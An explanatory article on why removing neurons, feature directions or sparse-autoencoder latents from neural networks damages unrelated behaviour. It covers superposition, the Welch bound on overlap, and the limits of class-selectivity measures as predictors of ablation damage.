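# Off-target damage when removing components from polysemantic neural networks

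## What is removed from a network, and why can other behaviour suffer?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often billions of them, set during training. Researchers sometimes switch off part of a trained network to learn what that part does or to stop the network from doing something, such as reciting a private fact. This removal is called an *ablation*, and the behaviour it is meant to stop is the *target behaviour*. Any other change in behaviour, good or bad, is an *off-target effect*. Harmful off-target effects make up the *collateral loss*, which shows up as lower accuracy on other tasks or worse predictions of ordinary text. The vocabulary comes from pharmacology, where a drug designed to act on one protein often acts on others too.

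### Activations, neurons and features

For each input, a layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called its *activations*, from which the next layer computes its own list. A list of 512 numbers is a vector in a 512-dimensional space. Many layers apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately, and each of these entries is called a *neuron*. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

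Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention heads with blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads carry information from one word to another. Heads and MLP blocks all add their output to a shared running total, the *residual stream*, from which every later part reads (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A change early in the network can therefore affect every later part.

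A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and tentatively uses the one that defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the feature's activation must both predict the property and influence how the model responds to it.

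Some neurons respond to a single feature, while others, called *polysemantic* neurons, respond to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, documents neurons that detect curves at particular angles. The same classifier has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Visualisations of what activates it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle trait common to all of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

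Responding to several concepts does not by itself make a neuron dangerous to remove. If a neuron fired on Korean text but nothing downstream depended on that, removing it would not harm the network's handling of Korean. The definition in Barez and colleagues accounts for this by counting a neuron as polysemantic only if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and interventions on it change the behaviour associated with both.

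Many researchers now look for features in *directions* that run across several neurons. On this view the activation vector h is a sum,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where w₁ is the direction of feature 1 and f₁ says how strongly the feature is present. To read feature 1, a later neuron takes the dot product of h with w₁, which measures how far h extends along that direction. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks should favour this format because most of their computation is linear, so one later neuron can pick out a feature in a single step. It does not hold for everything. Some quantities in language models vary along curves, and some concepts take up several dimensions.

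### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are *almost* at right angles. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. This overlap causes *interference*, in which a reading along w₁ returns f₁ plus a share of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with w₁.

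Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce superposition. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then restore them through a ReLU. When every feature was present in every input, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

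When features are rare, a network can make fewer errors by having them share a dimension than by leaving some out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two on-or-off features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A ReLU reads both correctly unless they occur together. If each is independently present on 1% of inputs, they occur together once in 10,000 inputs, whereas a network that kept only one of them would make an error once in 100.

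The next example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that also appeared in the trained toy models. Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, at strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the result is exactly right for any value of t. If all three features are active at strength t, they cancel and h is the zero vector, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. If two are active at strength t, each reads t/2, half its true strength.

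### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as Shi and colleagues show with a rotation. Their example starts with two features in two dimensions, each lying along its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers both features in full.

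In the rotated network, zeroing one neuron to remove feature 1 changes both readings to (f₁ + f₂)/2, so half of feature 1 remains and feature 2 is corrupted. Removing the *direction* w₁ instead erases feature 1 and leaves feature 2 intact. Under superposition, however, no choice of axes separates all the features in this way.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one on-or-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Shi and colleagues report that in toy models with enough dimensions for each feature to have its own, random initial weights still put several features on one neuron, and regularisation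 or noise kept them there. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural solution uses neurons that track x + y and x − y, which look polysemantic to anyone who tests x and y one at a time.

The post still attributes a substantial fraction of real polysemanticity to superposition, and acknowledges that it does not concretely demonstrate the alternatives in a real model. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained network.

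### Units and ways of removing them

A *unit* is whatever the experimenter removes. It can be a neuron, a direction in activation space, a *latent* of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), or a coarser piece such as a whole attention head or MLP block. An SAE is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of learned directions, and the latents are the coefficients. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and large coefficients, so that only a few latents are nonzero at a time. For a layer with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 in detail.

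*Zero ablation* replaces a unit's activation with zero. *Mean ablation* replaces it with its average over some set of inputs, and *resample ablation* replaces it with its value on a different input. *Projection* removes a direction u of length 1 from h by subtracting the part of h along u, leaving h − (h·u)u. Ablating an SAE latent typically means subtracting its coefficient times its direction.

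These operations delete different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant, such as generic grammar processing in a set of similar sentences. Zero ablation deletes the constant information as well.

Whatever the unit and the method, collateral loss can arise in four ways.

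### The unit hosts several features

Suppressing Korean by zeroing the neuron that Bricken and colleagues describe would also remove whatever that neuron contributes on citations and HTTP requests. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, measured what looks like a similar effect. For each of 12 factual relations, such as a company and its chief executive, they ranked the neurons of two Llama-2 models by how well their activity singled out prompts about that relation. They then zeroed the top 3,000, which in the smaller model is under 0.4% of the 835,584 neurons they considered. Zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Zeroing the neurons for "which constellation is this star in?" also made both models worse at answering "which continent is this landmark on?", although the two sets of questions have almost no subjects in common.

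The example is not conclusive, because Liu and colleagues suggest that both relations may draw on an abstract notion of location. In that case, the neurons would represent one feature with two uses.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence about shared neurons in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. In every model they examined, even the neurons most salient for a concept were polysemantic. Intervening only when a neuron's activation was in the range typical of the target concept did substantially less damage to other concepts than masking the neuron completely. This is the expected result if much of the damage from masking came from other features in the same neuron.

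### Feature directions overlap

Removing a direction instead of a neuron does not help if the directions overlap. Suppose an experimenter removes feature 1 from the three features at 120 degrees by projecting out w₁. The table shows the reading of feature 2 before and after, with every active feature at strength 1.

| Active features | Feature 2 before | Feature 2 after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 alone | 1 | 3/4 |
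| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 0 |

The edit does the most damage in the last row. Feature 1 is absent from that input, but w₂ + w₃ = −w₁, so the activation vector lies entirely along w₁ and the projection deletes all of it. In the middle row the edit helps, because it removes interference from feature 1. The same edit therefore weakens, strengthens or erases the same bystander feature, depending on what else is in the input. Subtracting an SAE latent for feature 1 would leave the activation in the last row unchanged, because the ReLU sets that latent to zero there.

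In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of leakage in real language models, although they added directions, whereas an ablation removes them. They paired SAE features with unrelated meanings in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, and sorted the pairs by how much their directions overlapped. Pushing the activations along one direction shifted the predicted next word towards the meaning of the other. The shift grew with the overlap, even after they controlled for similarity of meaning, but the effect was much weaker in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M. The minimum overlap in a network depends on its number of features and dimensions.

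### The feature serves several behaviours

Even if a unit carries exactly one feature and overlaps with nothing else, removing it can harm other behaviour, because the network may use that feature for more than the target behaviour. Pharmacologists call the equivalent *on-target toxicity*, when a drug binds only the intended protein but harms the patient because healthy tissue also needs that protein. Greater precision would not prevent the harm in either case.

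In Liu and colleagues' experiments, zeroing the neurons for "who is this person's father?" also lowered accuracy on "who is this person's mother?". In the smaller model, the two sets of 3,000 neurons share 2,053 members, and the overlap plausibly reflects the idea of a parent. However, the two sets of questions also concern many of the same people, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines a smaller and cleaner case, the word "match", which can mean a game or a stick for lighting fires. Ablating neurons that do not distinguish the two senses damaged both equally, while ablating neurons selective for one sense was 5.5 times as targeted.

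Some features or functions may contribute to nearly every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks, from addition to school science questions. Ablating the set for one task hurt an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own set did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six sets. In every task, one of these heads attends mostly to the marker that opens the text. Li and Subramani consider two explanations. The shared components may be general-purpose machinery that every task needs, or they may be blocks so large that they hold different features for different tasks. Their data do not show which is correct, but removing smaller units could reduce the damage only if the second explanation is correct.

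### The edit produces unfamiliar activations

Training fits the later layers to the activations that the intact network produces. An ablation can give them values that never occurred in training, and their output may then get worse on tasks unrelated to the removed unit. Setting a component to zero often causes this problem. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that zero can be a highly unusual value for a component, so setting it to zero sends later components a strong, abnormal signal when the experimenter meant to send none.

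*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes cutting language models down to the components that a single task requires. The reduced model had to keep more of the original to perform well when the discarded components were replaced with zeros rather than average values. The proposed reason is that zeroing even a component irrelevant to the task can push relevant ones in later layers outside their normal range. An average value is much less likely to do this.

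This kind of loss reflects the replacement value more than the unit's function, and which value does less damage differs between networks. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing a unit's activation with zero did significantly less damage than replacing it with the mean.

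## How much damage does overlap make unavoidable?

Overlap between feature directions is the only one of the four causes of collateral loss with a known mathematical minimum. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the squared overlaps between their directions add up to at least a fixed total, however training arranges them. Removing one direction therefore also removes part of the others, at least on average.

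### The minimum total overlap

Suppose a layer of m neurons represents d features, with d greater than m, and each feature i has a direction wᵢ of length 1. The overlap of features i and j is the dot product wᵢ·wⱼ. It is 0 when the directions are at right angles, 1 when they coincide and −1 when they are opposite.

Write wᵢ(a) for the entry of direction wᵢ on neuron a. For any two neurons a and b, define

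S(a,b) = w₁(a)w₁(b) + w₂(a)w₂(b) + … + w_d(a)w_d(b).

S(a,a) is the total squared length of all the features along neuron a. Each feature has a squared length of 1, so the m values of S(a,a) add up to d. The minimum follows in four steps.

1. Add up (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all ordered pairs of features, including each feature paired with itself. Multiplying out the dot products and regrouping turns this into the sum of S(a,b)² over all ordered pairs of neurons.
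2. Drop the terms in which a and b differ. They are squares, so dropping them cannot increase the sum.
3. The terms that remain are the squares of m numbers whose total is d. Such a sum is smallest when the numbers are equal, so it is at least m × (d/m)² = d²/m.
4. The pairs of a feature with itself contribute 1 each, or d altogether. Subtracting them leaves at least d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m for the pairs of different features.

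There are d(d − 1) such pairs, and the largest squared overlap is at least as big as the average one. Some pair must therefore have an overlap, ignoring its sign, of at least

√( (d − m) / (m(d − 1)) ).

This is the *Welch bound*, which L. R. Welch published in 1974 while studying signals for multichannel communication. In *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009) derive both results from the eigenvalues of the table of overlaps and show that the total is smallest exactly when the directions form a *tight frame*. In a tight frame the features cover the space evenly, so the squared overlaps of all d features with any direction of length 1 add up to d/m.

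The three features at 120 degrees in two dimensions are a tight frame, so they reach the minimum total of 3 × 1/2 = 3/2. Each of the six ordered pairs contributes 1/4.

### What an ablation removes

Projecting out wᵢ changes every other direction wⱼ to wⱼ − (wⱼ·wᵢ)wᵢ. Its squared length falls from 1 to 1 − (wⱼ·wᵢ)², so the share lost equals the squared overlap. In the 120-degree example this share was 1/4, which is why the reading of feature 2 on its own fell from 1 to 3/4. The total loss across the other directions, averaged over all possible targets, is at least (d − m)/m per removed feature.

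With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that minimum is 9, so removing one feature takes, on average, at least nine features' worth of squared length from the others. Divided evenly among the other 9,999 features, this is about 0.0009 each, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.03. Arranging the directions carefully reduces the total only slightly, because random directions have an average squared overlap of 0.001, for a total of about 10.

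Zeroing a neuron removes everything the features place on it, which is S(a,a). This averages d/m over the neurons, or ten features' worth, and in a tight frame it is exactly that for every neuron. The target has length 1, so it can account for at most one of the ten, and only if it lies entirely on that neuron. A target spread evenly over all 1,000 neurons accounts for 0.001 of one feature's worth. Projecting out the target's own direction also removes ten features' worth, but the target always accounts for one of them.

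The losses grow with the number of directions removed. In the evenly spread code, projecting out 100 features removes 100 of the 1,000 dimensions and as much squared length as 1,000 features have in total. The targets account for 100 features' worth of that loss, so the other 9,900 features lose about 9% of their squared length on average.

### Which features bear the loss

The minimum applies to the sum of the losses and does not determine how they are distributed across individual features. Three arrangements of the same 10,000 features show how much that distribution can vary.

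| Arrangement | Total that removing one feature takes from others | Features that lose |
|---|---|---|
| All features evenly spread, with overlaps near 0.03 | 9 | All 9,999 others, about 0.09% each |
| 1,000 groups of ten, each group on one shared direction | 9 | The nine others in the group, completely |
| 500 features with a dimension each, 9,500 evenly spread over the other 500 | 0 or 18 | None if the target has its own dimension; otherwise 9,499 features, about 0.19% each |

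The grouped arrangement is a scaled version of a construction in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026). It reaches the minimum exactly but is useless as a code, because no later layer could distinguish the ten features in a group. The opposite pairs in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues concentrate overlap in a similar but milder way, and projecting out either feature in a pair erases the other.

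*Feature capacity* describes how the loss varies between features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it as the fraction of a dimension that a network devotes to a feature. For directions of length 1, the definition reduces to

Cᵢ = 1 / (1 + the sum of feature i's squared overlaps with all other features).

Projecting out feature i therefore takes a total of 1/Cᵢ − 1 from the other features. A feature at right angles to all the rest has a capacity of 1, so removing it takes nothing from them. In the evenly spread code, every capacity is 0.1, so the total is again 9. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, so giving one feature a larger share leaves less for the rest.

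Scherlis and colleagues also worked out how training should allocate capacity in a toy model with quadratic neurons and independent features. The best allocation gives each of the most important features its own dimension, drops the least important ones and has those in between share dimensions. A feature's importance is its weight in the task the network learns. The middle range is wider when features are rarer. By their formula, if each feature is present in one input in 1,000, with positive and negative values of equal size, sharing extends to features about 500 times less important than the least important one with its own dimension. If the features are common enough, none share dimensions.

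If larger networks behave similarly, moderately important features would be the riskiest to remove and the most exposed when an experimenter removes something else. However, the allocation depends on the model. The quadratic networks put all the sharing features into one large block, where each can interfere with any other. The ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues formed small separate groups, which would confine the damage to a few features but make it worse for those features.

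### How much signal is lost

Squared length does not depend on how often a feature occurs. To estimate the loss on real inputs, suppose that the code is evenly spread and that each of the 10,000 features is independently present on one input in 1,000, with strength s and a random sign. About ten features are then active at a time. A projection removes the part of h along wᵢ, and the square of that part measures how much signal is removed.

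Over 1,000 inputs, the target is present about once, and the projection then removes s² of its signal. On every input, the projection also removes the part of the other features that lies along the same direction. Ten active features contribute about 0.0009s² each. Their signs are random, so the products between different features average to zero, and the contributions add up to 0.009s² per input, or 9s² over the 1,000 inputs. The projection thus removes nine times as much signal from the other features as from the target.

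Nearly all of that loss occurs on inputs where the target is absent. Projecting out the direction only when the target is present still removes s² from the target, but it removes only about 0.009s² from the other features, 99.9% less than projecting it out on every input. This is the geometric argument for conditional interventions, which act only on inputs that contain the target. They need a way to detect the target, which is fairly easy in this example because leakage from the other features produces a reading of about 0.095s when the target is absent, compared with s when it is present.

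The total loss is large compared with the target's signal, but each bystander loses very little. On an input without the target, the projection changes a typical bystander's reading by about 0.095s × 0.03, or 0.003s. Leakage already disturbs that reading by about 0.095s, so the edit adds little to the error the network already has to work with. In an evenly spread code, overlap alone is therefore unlikely to make removing a single direction harmful. The risk comes from removing many directions, or from removing a target whose overlap is concentrated on a few features.

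### What the minimum leaves open

The calculation concerns the geometry of one layer. As Shi and colleagues point out, such bounds do not directly limit the loss on a task. A small change in a critical feature may matter more than removing half of an unused one. Setting an upper limit on the damage also requires knowing how later layers respond.

Later layers cannot avoid the interference by replacing the dot product along each feature's own direction with a better linear readout. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for independent features of equal variance in a tight frame, the best linear readout reduces the squared error by a factor of d/m, which is ten in the example. But it does so by shrinking its estimate of each feature to a tenth of the true strength. Borobia and colleagues show that the same lower bound on the ratio of interference to signal applies to every linear readout, so scaling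 the features back up restores the interference.

A nonlinear readout can do better. If a later neuron responds only to readings above s/2, leakage of about 0.095s or a change of 0.003s will rarely trigger it. Shi and colleagues stress that this depends on which features occur together, as the three features at 120 degrees illustrate.

Correlations between features also change the result. Suppose two bystanders always occur together at equal strength, and their overlaps with the target are 0.03 and −0.03. Their contributions along the target's direction cancel, so projecting out that direction removes nothing from their combined signal. If both overlaps are 0.03, the contributions add, and the projection removes twice as much squared signal as it would if the bystanders were independent. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines *effective interference* by what features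 contribute to one another's reconstruction, which depends on both the overlap of their directions and how the features activate in the data.

Some overlap may also be useful to the network. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which the arrangement of the directions represents how concepts relate. In the structural case, removing one direction would disturb the directions of related concepts because their overlap represents that relationship, and a code with less overlap would lose this information.

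### Overlap in trained models

Nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so researchers measure overlap between the directions that SAEs have learned. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released matrices of directions, 24 from SAEs and 16 from the MLP blocks of a hybrid model. For each matrix they calculated the average interference under the best linear readout, rescaled so that every feature had its full strength. This average was between 0.55% and 20% above the theoretical minimum. For random matrices of the same shape, it was within 0.05% of the minimum.

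The minimum is thus a fair estimate of the average interference that a linear readout faces in these dictionaries, although raw overlaps can be larger. Average interference rises above the minimum when allocation is uneven, which makes some directions much harder to read separately than others. In one comparison, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model stayed within 0.65% of the minimum in all ten layers tested, while SAEs trained on the real model had more interference than their counterparts in every layer. The unevenness therefore seems to reflect what the model had learned. The method has a weakness, because it counts SAE latents that never activate, which take up directions but play no part in what the model does.

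Gong and colleagues found that 85.5% of the raw overlaps between SAE features in one layer of Pythia-70M were below 0.1. The other 14.5% were at or above 0.1, a level that only about 1% of pairs of random directions would reach in the model's 512 dimensions. When they grouped features that overlapped strongly, most groups contained a single feature. So a typical feature in these models has no very close neighbours, but a minority have several, and the average overlap is a poor guide to the risk of removing any particular feature.

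### Does overlap predict effects?

Gong and colleagues came closest to testing this question. They added one feature's direction and found larger shifts towards unrelated features that overlapped with it more. For each sentence, they tried strengths from −20 to 20 and kept the result that most favoured the unrelated feature. They therefore measured how far interference can go when someone tunes the intervention to exploit it, and a fixed ablation could cause much less interference.

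The follow-up by Gong and colleagues also suggests that overlap matters only when the bystander feature itself influences the output. The effects were originally about a hundred times weaker in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M, but only about ten times weaker after they excluded features whose directions had little effect on their own words.

Removing a unit can also have very different effects from strengthening it. When Gong and colleagues changed single neurons, those connected to more features usually had larger effects. The exceptions were a few neurons connected to more than 500 groups of features. Amplifying these had very large effects, but masking them had less effect than masking neurons with fewer connections. Steering experiments, in which researchers add a direction, may therefore be a poor guide to the damage from ablation.

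In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured a feature's crowding as its average overlap with its 50 nearest neighbours in the SAE. For features related to refusing harmful requests, they also found the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. More crowded features tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength reached −0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, where −1 would be perfect inverse ordering. It was about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B, among features that responded to steering, crowding did not predict which needed less strength.

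Khan and colleagues' explanation is that pushing one feature also pushes its neighbours. In the Gemma-2-9B layer, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that resisted steering. If they are right, overlap transmits an intervention from one feature to another. But these neighbours helped with the intended behaviour, and Khan and colleagues left the effects on other behaviour for later work. They also tested only amplification. Their experiments therefore do not establish that crowded features cause more collateral change, although it is reasonable to suspect that they do.

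Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested that suspicion more directly. For 300 SAE features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's direction and counted how many features in a later layer moved by more than a set amount, relative to the size of the effect on the output. Several statistics available beforehand helped predict this spread, but the best predictor differed between models. Crowding was the best predictor only in GPT-2-small. In Pythia-70M, the best predictor was the feature's direct effect on the scores of possible next words.

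Duan then used all the statistics except activation strength to pick features that should steer cleanly, and tested them on new text. In GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen features caused less collateral change than features with poor predicted scores. The same was true, less convincingly, in Gemma-2-2B, but in Pythia-70M the difference was not statistically clear. Screening features in advance therefore seems possible, but a rule based on overlap alone would not transfer reliably between models.

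The overlap between two SAE directions can fail to predict the damage from an edit. Overlap indicates whether the features write similar things into the residual stream, while the effect of an edit depends on how sensitive later computations are to the direction that changes. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) adds that overlap does not show whether two features are active on the same text or whether one changes the other. Two features that each overlap little with a third can still activate it together. In an audit of a robot-control policy, average overlap also failed to track the damage from ablation.

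If overlap causes much of the damage, reducing overlap should help, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes making features almost orthogonal to better isolate interventions. It reports recall, the share of a reference text that reappears in the model's output, at several values of a tuning parameter. On text about animals, recall rose from 0.761 with the parameter at zero to 0.819 at its highest value. On text about locations, it was 0.898 at zero and 0.894 at the highest value, with no consistent trend in between.

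## Does a neuron's selectivity predict what its removal breaks?

Like overlap, a neuron's responses can be a misleading guide to the damage from removing it. *Response selectivity* is the extent to which a neuron responds to a single class or feature, and *causal selectivity* is the extent to which its removal affects only the target behaviour. A neuron can have either without the other. For example, removing a neuron that is active only on pictures of cats may affect more than the recognition of cats.

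### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues adapted a common measure of response selectivity from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. For each class of image, they averaged a neuron's activation over all the test images in that class. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

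For a ReLU neuron, whose activation is never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same average activation for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). A neuron that averages 2 on cats and 0.5 on everything else scores (2 − 0.5)/(2 + 0.5) = 0.6.

The index can underrate neurons that carry information about several classes. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is active at strength 1 for five of them and silent for the rest scores only 5/13, about 0.38, although it conveys one bit of information about the class. A neuron active for a single class scores 1 but conveys only 0.47 bits. Averaging also hides any neuron that signals different concepts at different levels of activation.

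The formula also leaves out later layers, which matters more for predicting damage. A neuron can score 1 even if nothing downstream depends on it, and multiplying all its activations by 1,000 doesn't change its score.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the index predicted damage in three image classifiers: a small fully connected network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer convolutional network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured the change in loss on test images. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a *feature map*, the output of one filter at every position in the image.

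In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which, unlike the index, counts information about several classes.

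Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network's performance. They measured selectivity for classes, and noted that selectivity for simpler features might behave differently.

### Losses that the overall average hides

Removing a unit can do harm even when overall loss changes little. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, if the removal made the network misclassify every example of one class and affected no other class, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

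In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing individual units affected accuracy on each class. One network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Those two classes account for about half of the overall loss.

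The bed unit was typical of its layer. Removing a unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points for over half of the units there. The largest loss was 50 points, although overall accuracy never fell by as much as one point. Taking the largest of 365 changes exaggerates the damage, because some classes will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by also removing random directions from the layer. The largest class losses were smaller for random directions, so the concentration of damage was a real property of the units.

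In these networks, removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger loss in the worst-hit class but a smaller loss overall. Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which class would lose the most. They trained a simple classifier on each unit's selectivity for every class, using units from three networks, and tested it on units from two others. It picked the right class for only 38% of units, though that is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

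One reason for such errors is that a single feature can serve several behaviours. The bed unit's response is easy to describe, but several classes depend on beds. Removing the unit to stop the network from recognising bedrooms would harm its recognition of youth hostels more than its recognition of bedrooms. Similarly, removing a waterfall unit also harmed recognition of fountains and hot springs.

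*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found units that mattered for most classes, units that mattered only for particular classes and units that did not matter at all. Telling these apart requires testing each class separately rather than relying on a single overall score.

### Depth, redundancy and training

Pooling neurons from different layers can also hide a relationship between selectivity and damage. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked the neurons of small fully connected networks and removed them cumulatively in that order. They preferred this to removing single neurons because other neurons often carry the same information, so removing just one may have little effect. One of their rankings used a measure closely related to the class selectivity index, and another used mutual information.

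Neither measure predicted importance well across all the neurons in a network. Within individual layers of ReLU networks, however, removing high-scoring neurons generally did more damage than removing low-scoring ones. This is an instance of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Neurons in deeper layers usually scored higher than those in the first layer, but many of them duplicated one another, while the rest of the network depended on the general features that the first layer supplied.

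Amjad and colleagues argue that this reconciles their results with those of Morcos and colleagues, but it does so only in part. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer in their convolutional networks and found no positive relationship. Those networks used batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in their own networks that used it. So the usefulness of the index seems to depend on the type of network as well as the layer.

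Redundancy makes the results of single removals particularly hard to interpret. Amjad and colleagues had to remove roughly the 250 highest-ranked neurons from the last hidden layer of one network before the network could no longer classify images, yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance. Many of them could therefore look useless if removed one at a time.

A network can also depend on neurons with zero selectivity. Amjad and colleagues describe two on-or-off neurons, each active equally often in both of two classes, where the correct class depends on whether exactly one of them is active. Each neuron's selectivity is zero because its average activation is the same for both classes, and no other index that examines neurons one at a time can detect its importance either. But if the two neurons are independent and equally likely to be on or off, removing either one reduces a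 network that relies on them from perfect accuracy to chance.

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether networks need selective neurons by adding the average selectivity index to the training objective, with a weight that could reward or penalise it. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a CIFAR-10 network, reducing selectivity 2.5-fold did not lower accuracy, and reducing it about 20-fold lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

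The networks might have merely moved their selectivity from single neurons to directions across several neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the directions with the highest class selectivity, and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity there too. Their experiments establish that a network can learn to do without much class selectivity, but not that someone can safely remove a selective neuron from a network that has already learned to use it.

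The importance of selective neurons also changes during training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues tracked a 50-layer ImageNet classifier through 90 passes over its training data. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass, then fell within a few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high near the output. Penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start impaired learning, but starting the penalty after one pass made little difference.

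Ranadive and colleagues then removed neurons from the fully trained network. Removing the most selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle parts, but more damage near the output. They describe the selective neurons in the earlier parts as a vestige of the first phase of training. Neurons with the same index value can therefore differ in how much damage their removal does, depending on where they are in the network.

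### Choosing neurons by an activity ratio

Language models have no fixed list of classes, so researchers usually compare a neuron's activity on two sets of text. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used a forget set, on which performance should fall, and a retain set, on which it should not. They measured importance by a neuron's average absolute activation and scored each neuron by

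score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They called the method *selective pruning*. At each step they removed the top-scoring 2% of the neurons in the MLP blocks and then recalculated the scores.

In one experiment, the forget set was computer code and the retain set was general text with most of the code filtered out. In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, cutting accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. When accuracy on general text had fallen by only 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder, as one would expect if they share features.

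These results demonstrate some causal selectivity, because Pochinkov and Schoots measured what happened after the removals. But the score itself measures only how neurons respond. Suppose one neuron averages 0.02 on code and 0.001 on general text, while another averages 2 on code and 1 on general text. Ignoring ε, their scores are 20 and 2. The method removes the less active neuron first, although the other is 100 times as active on code and may contribute far more to the model's performance on it.

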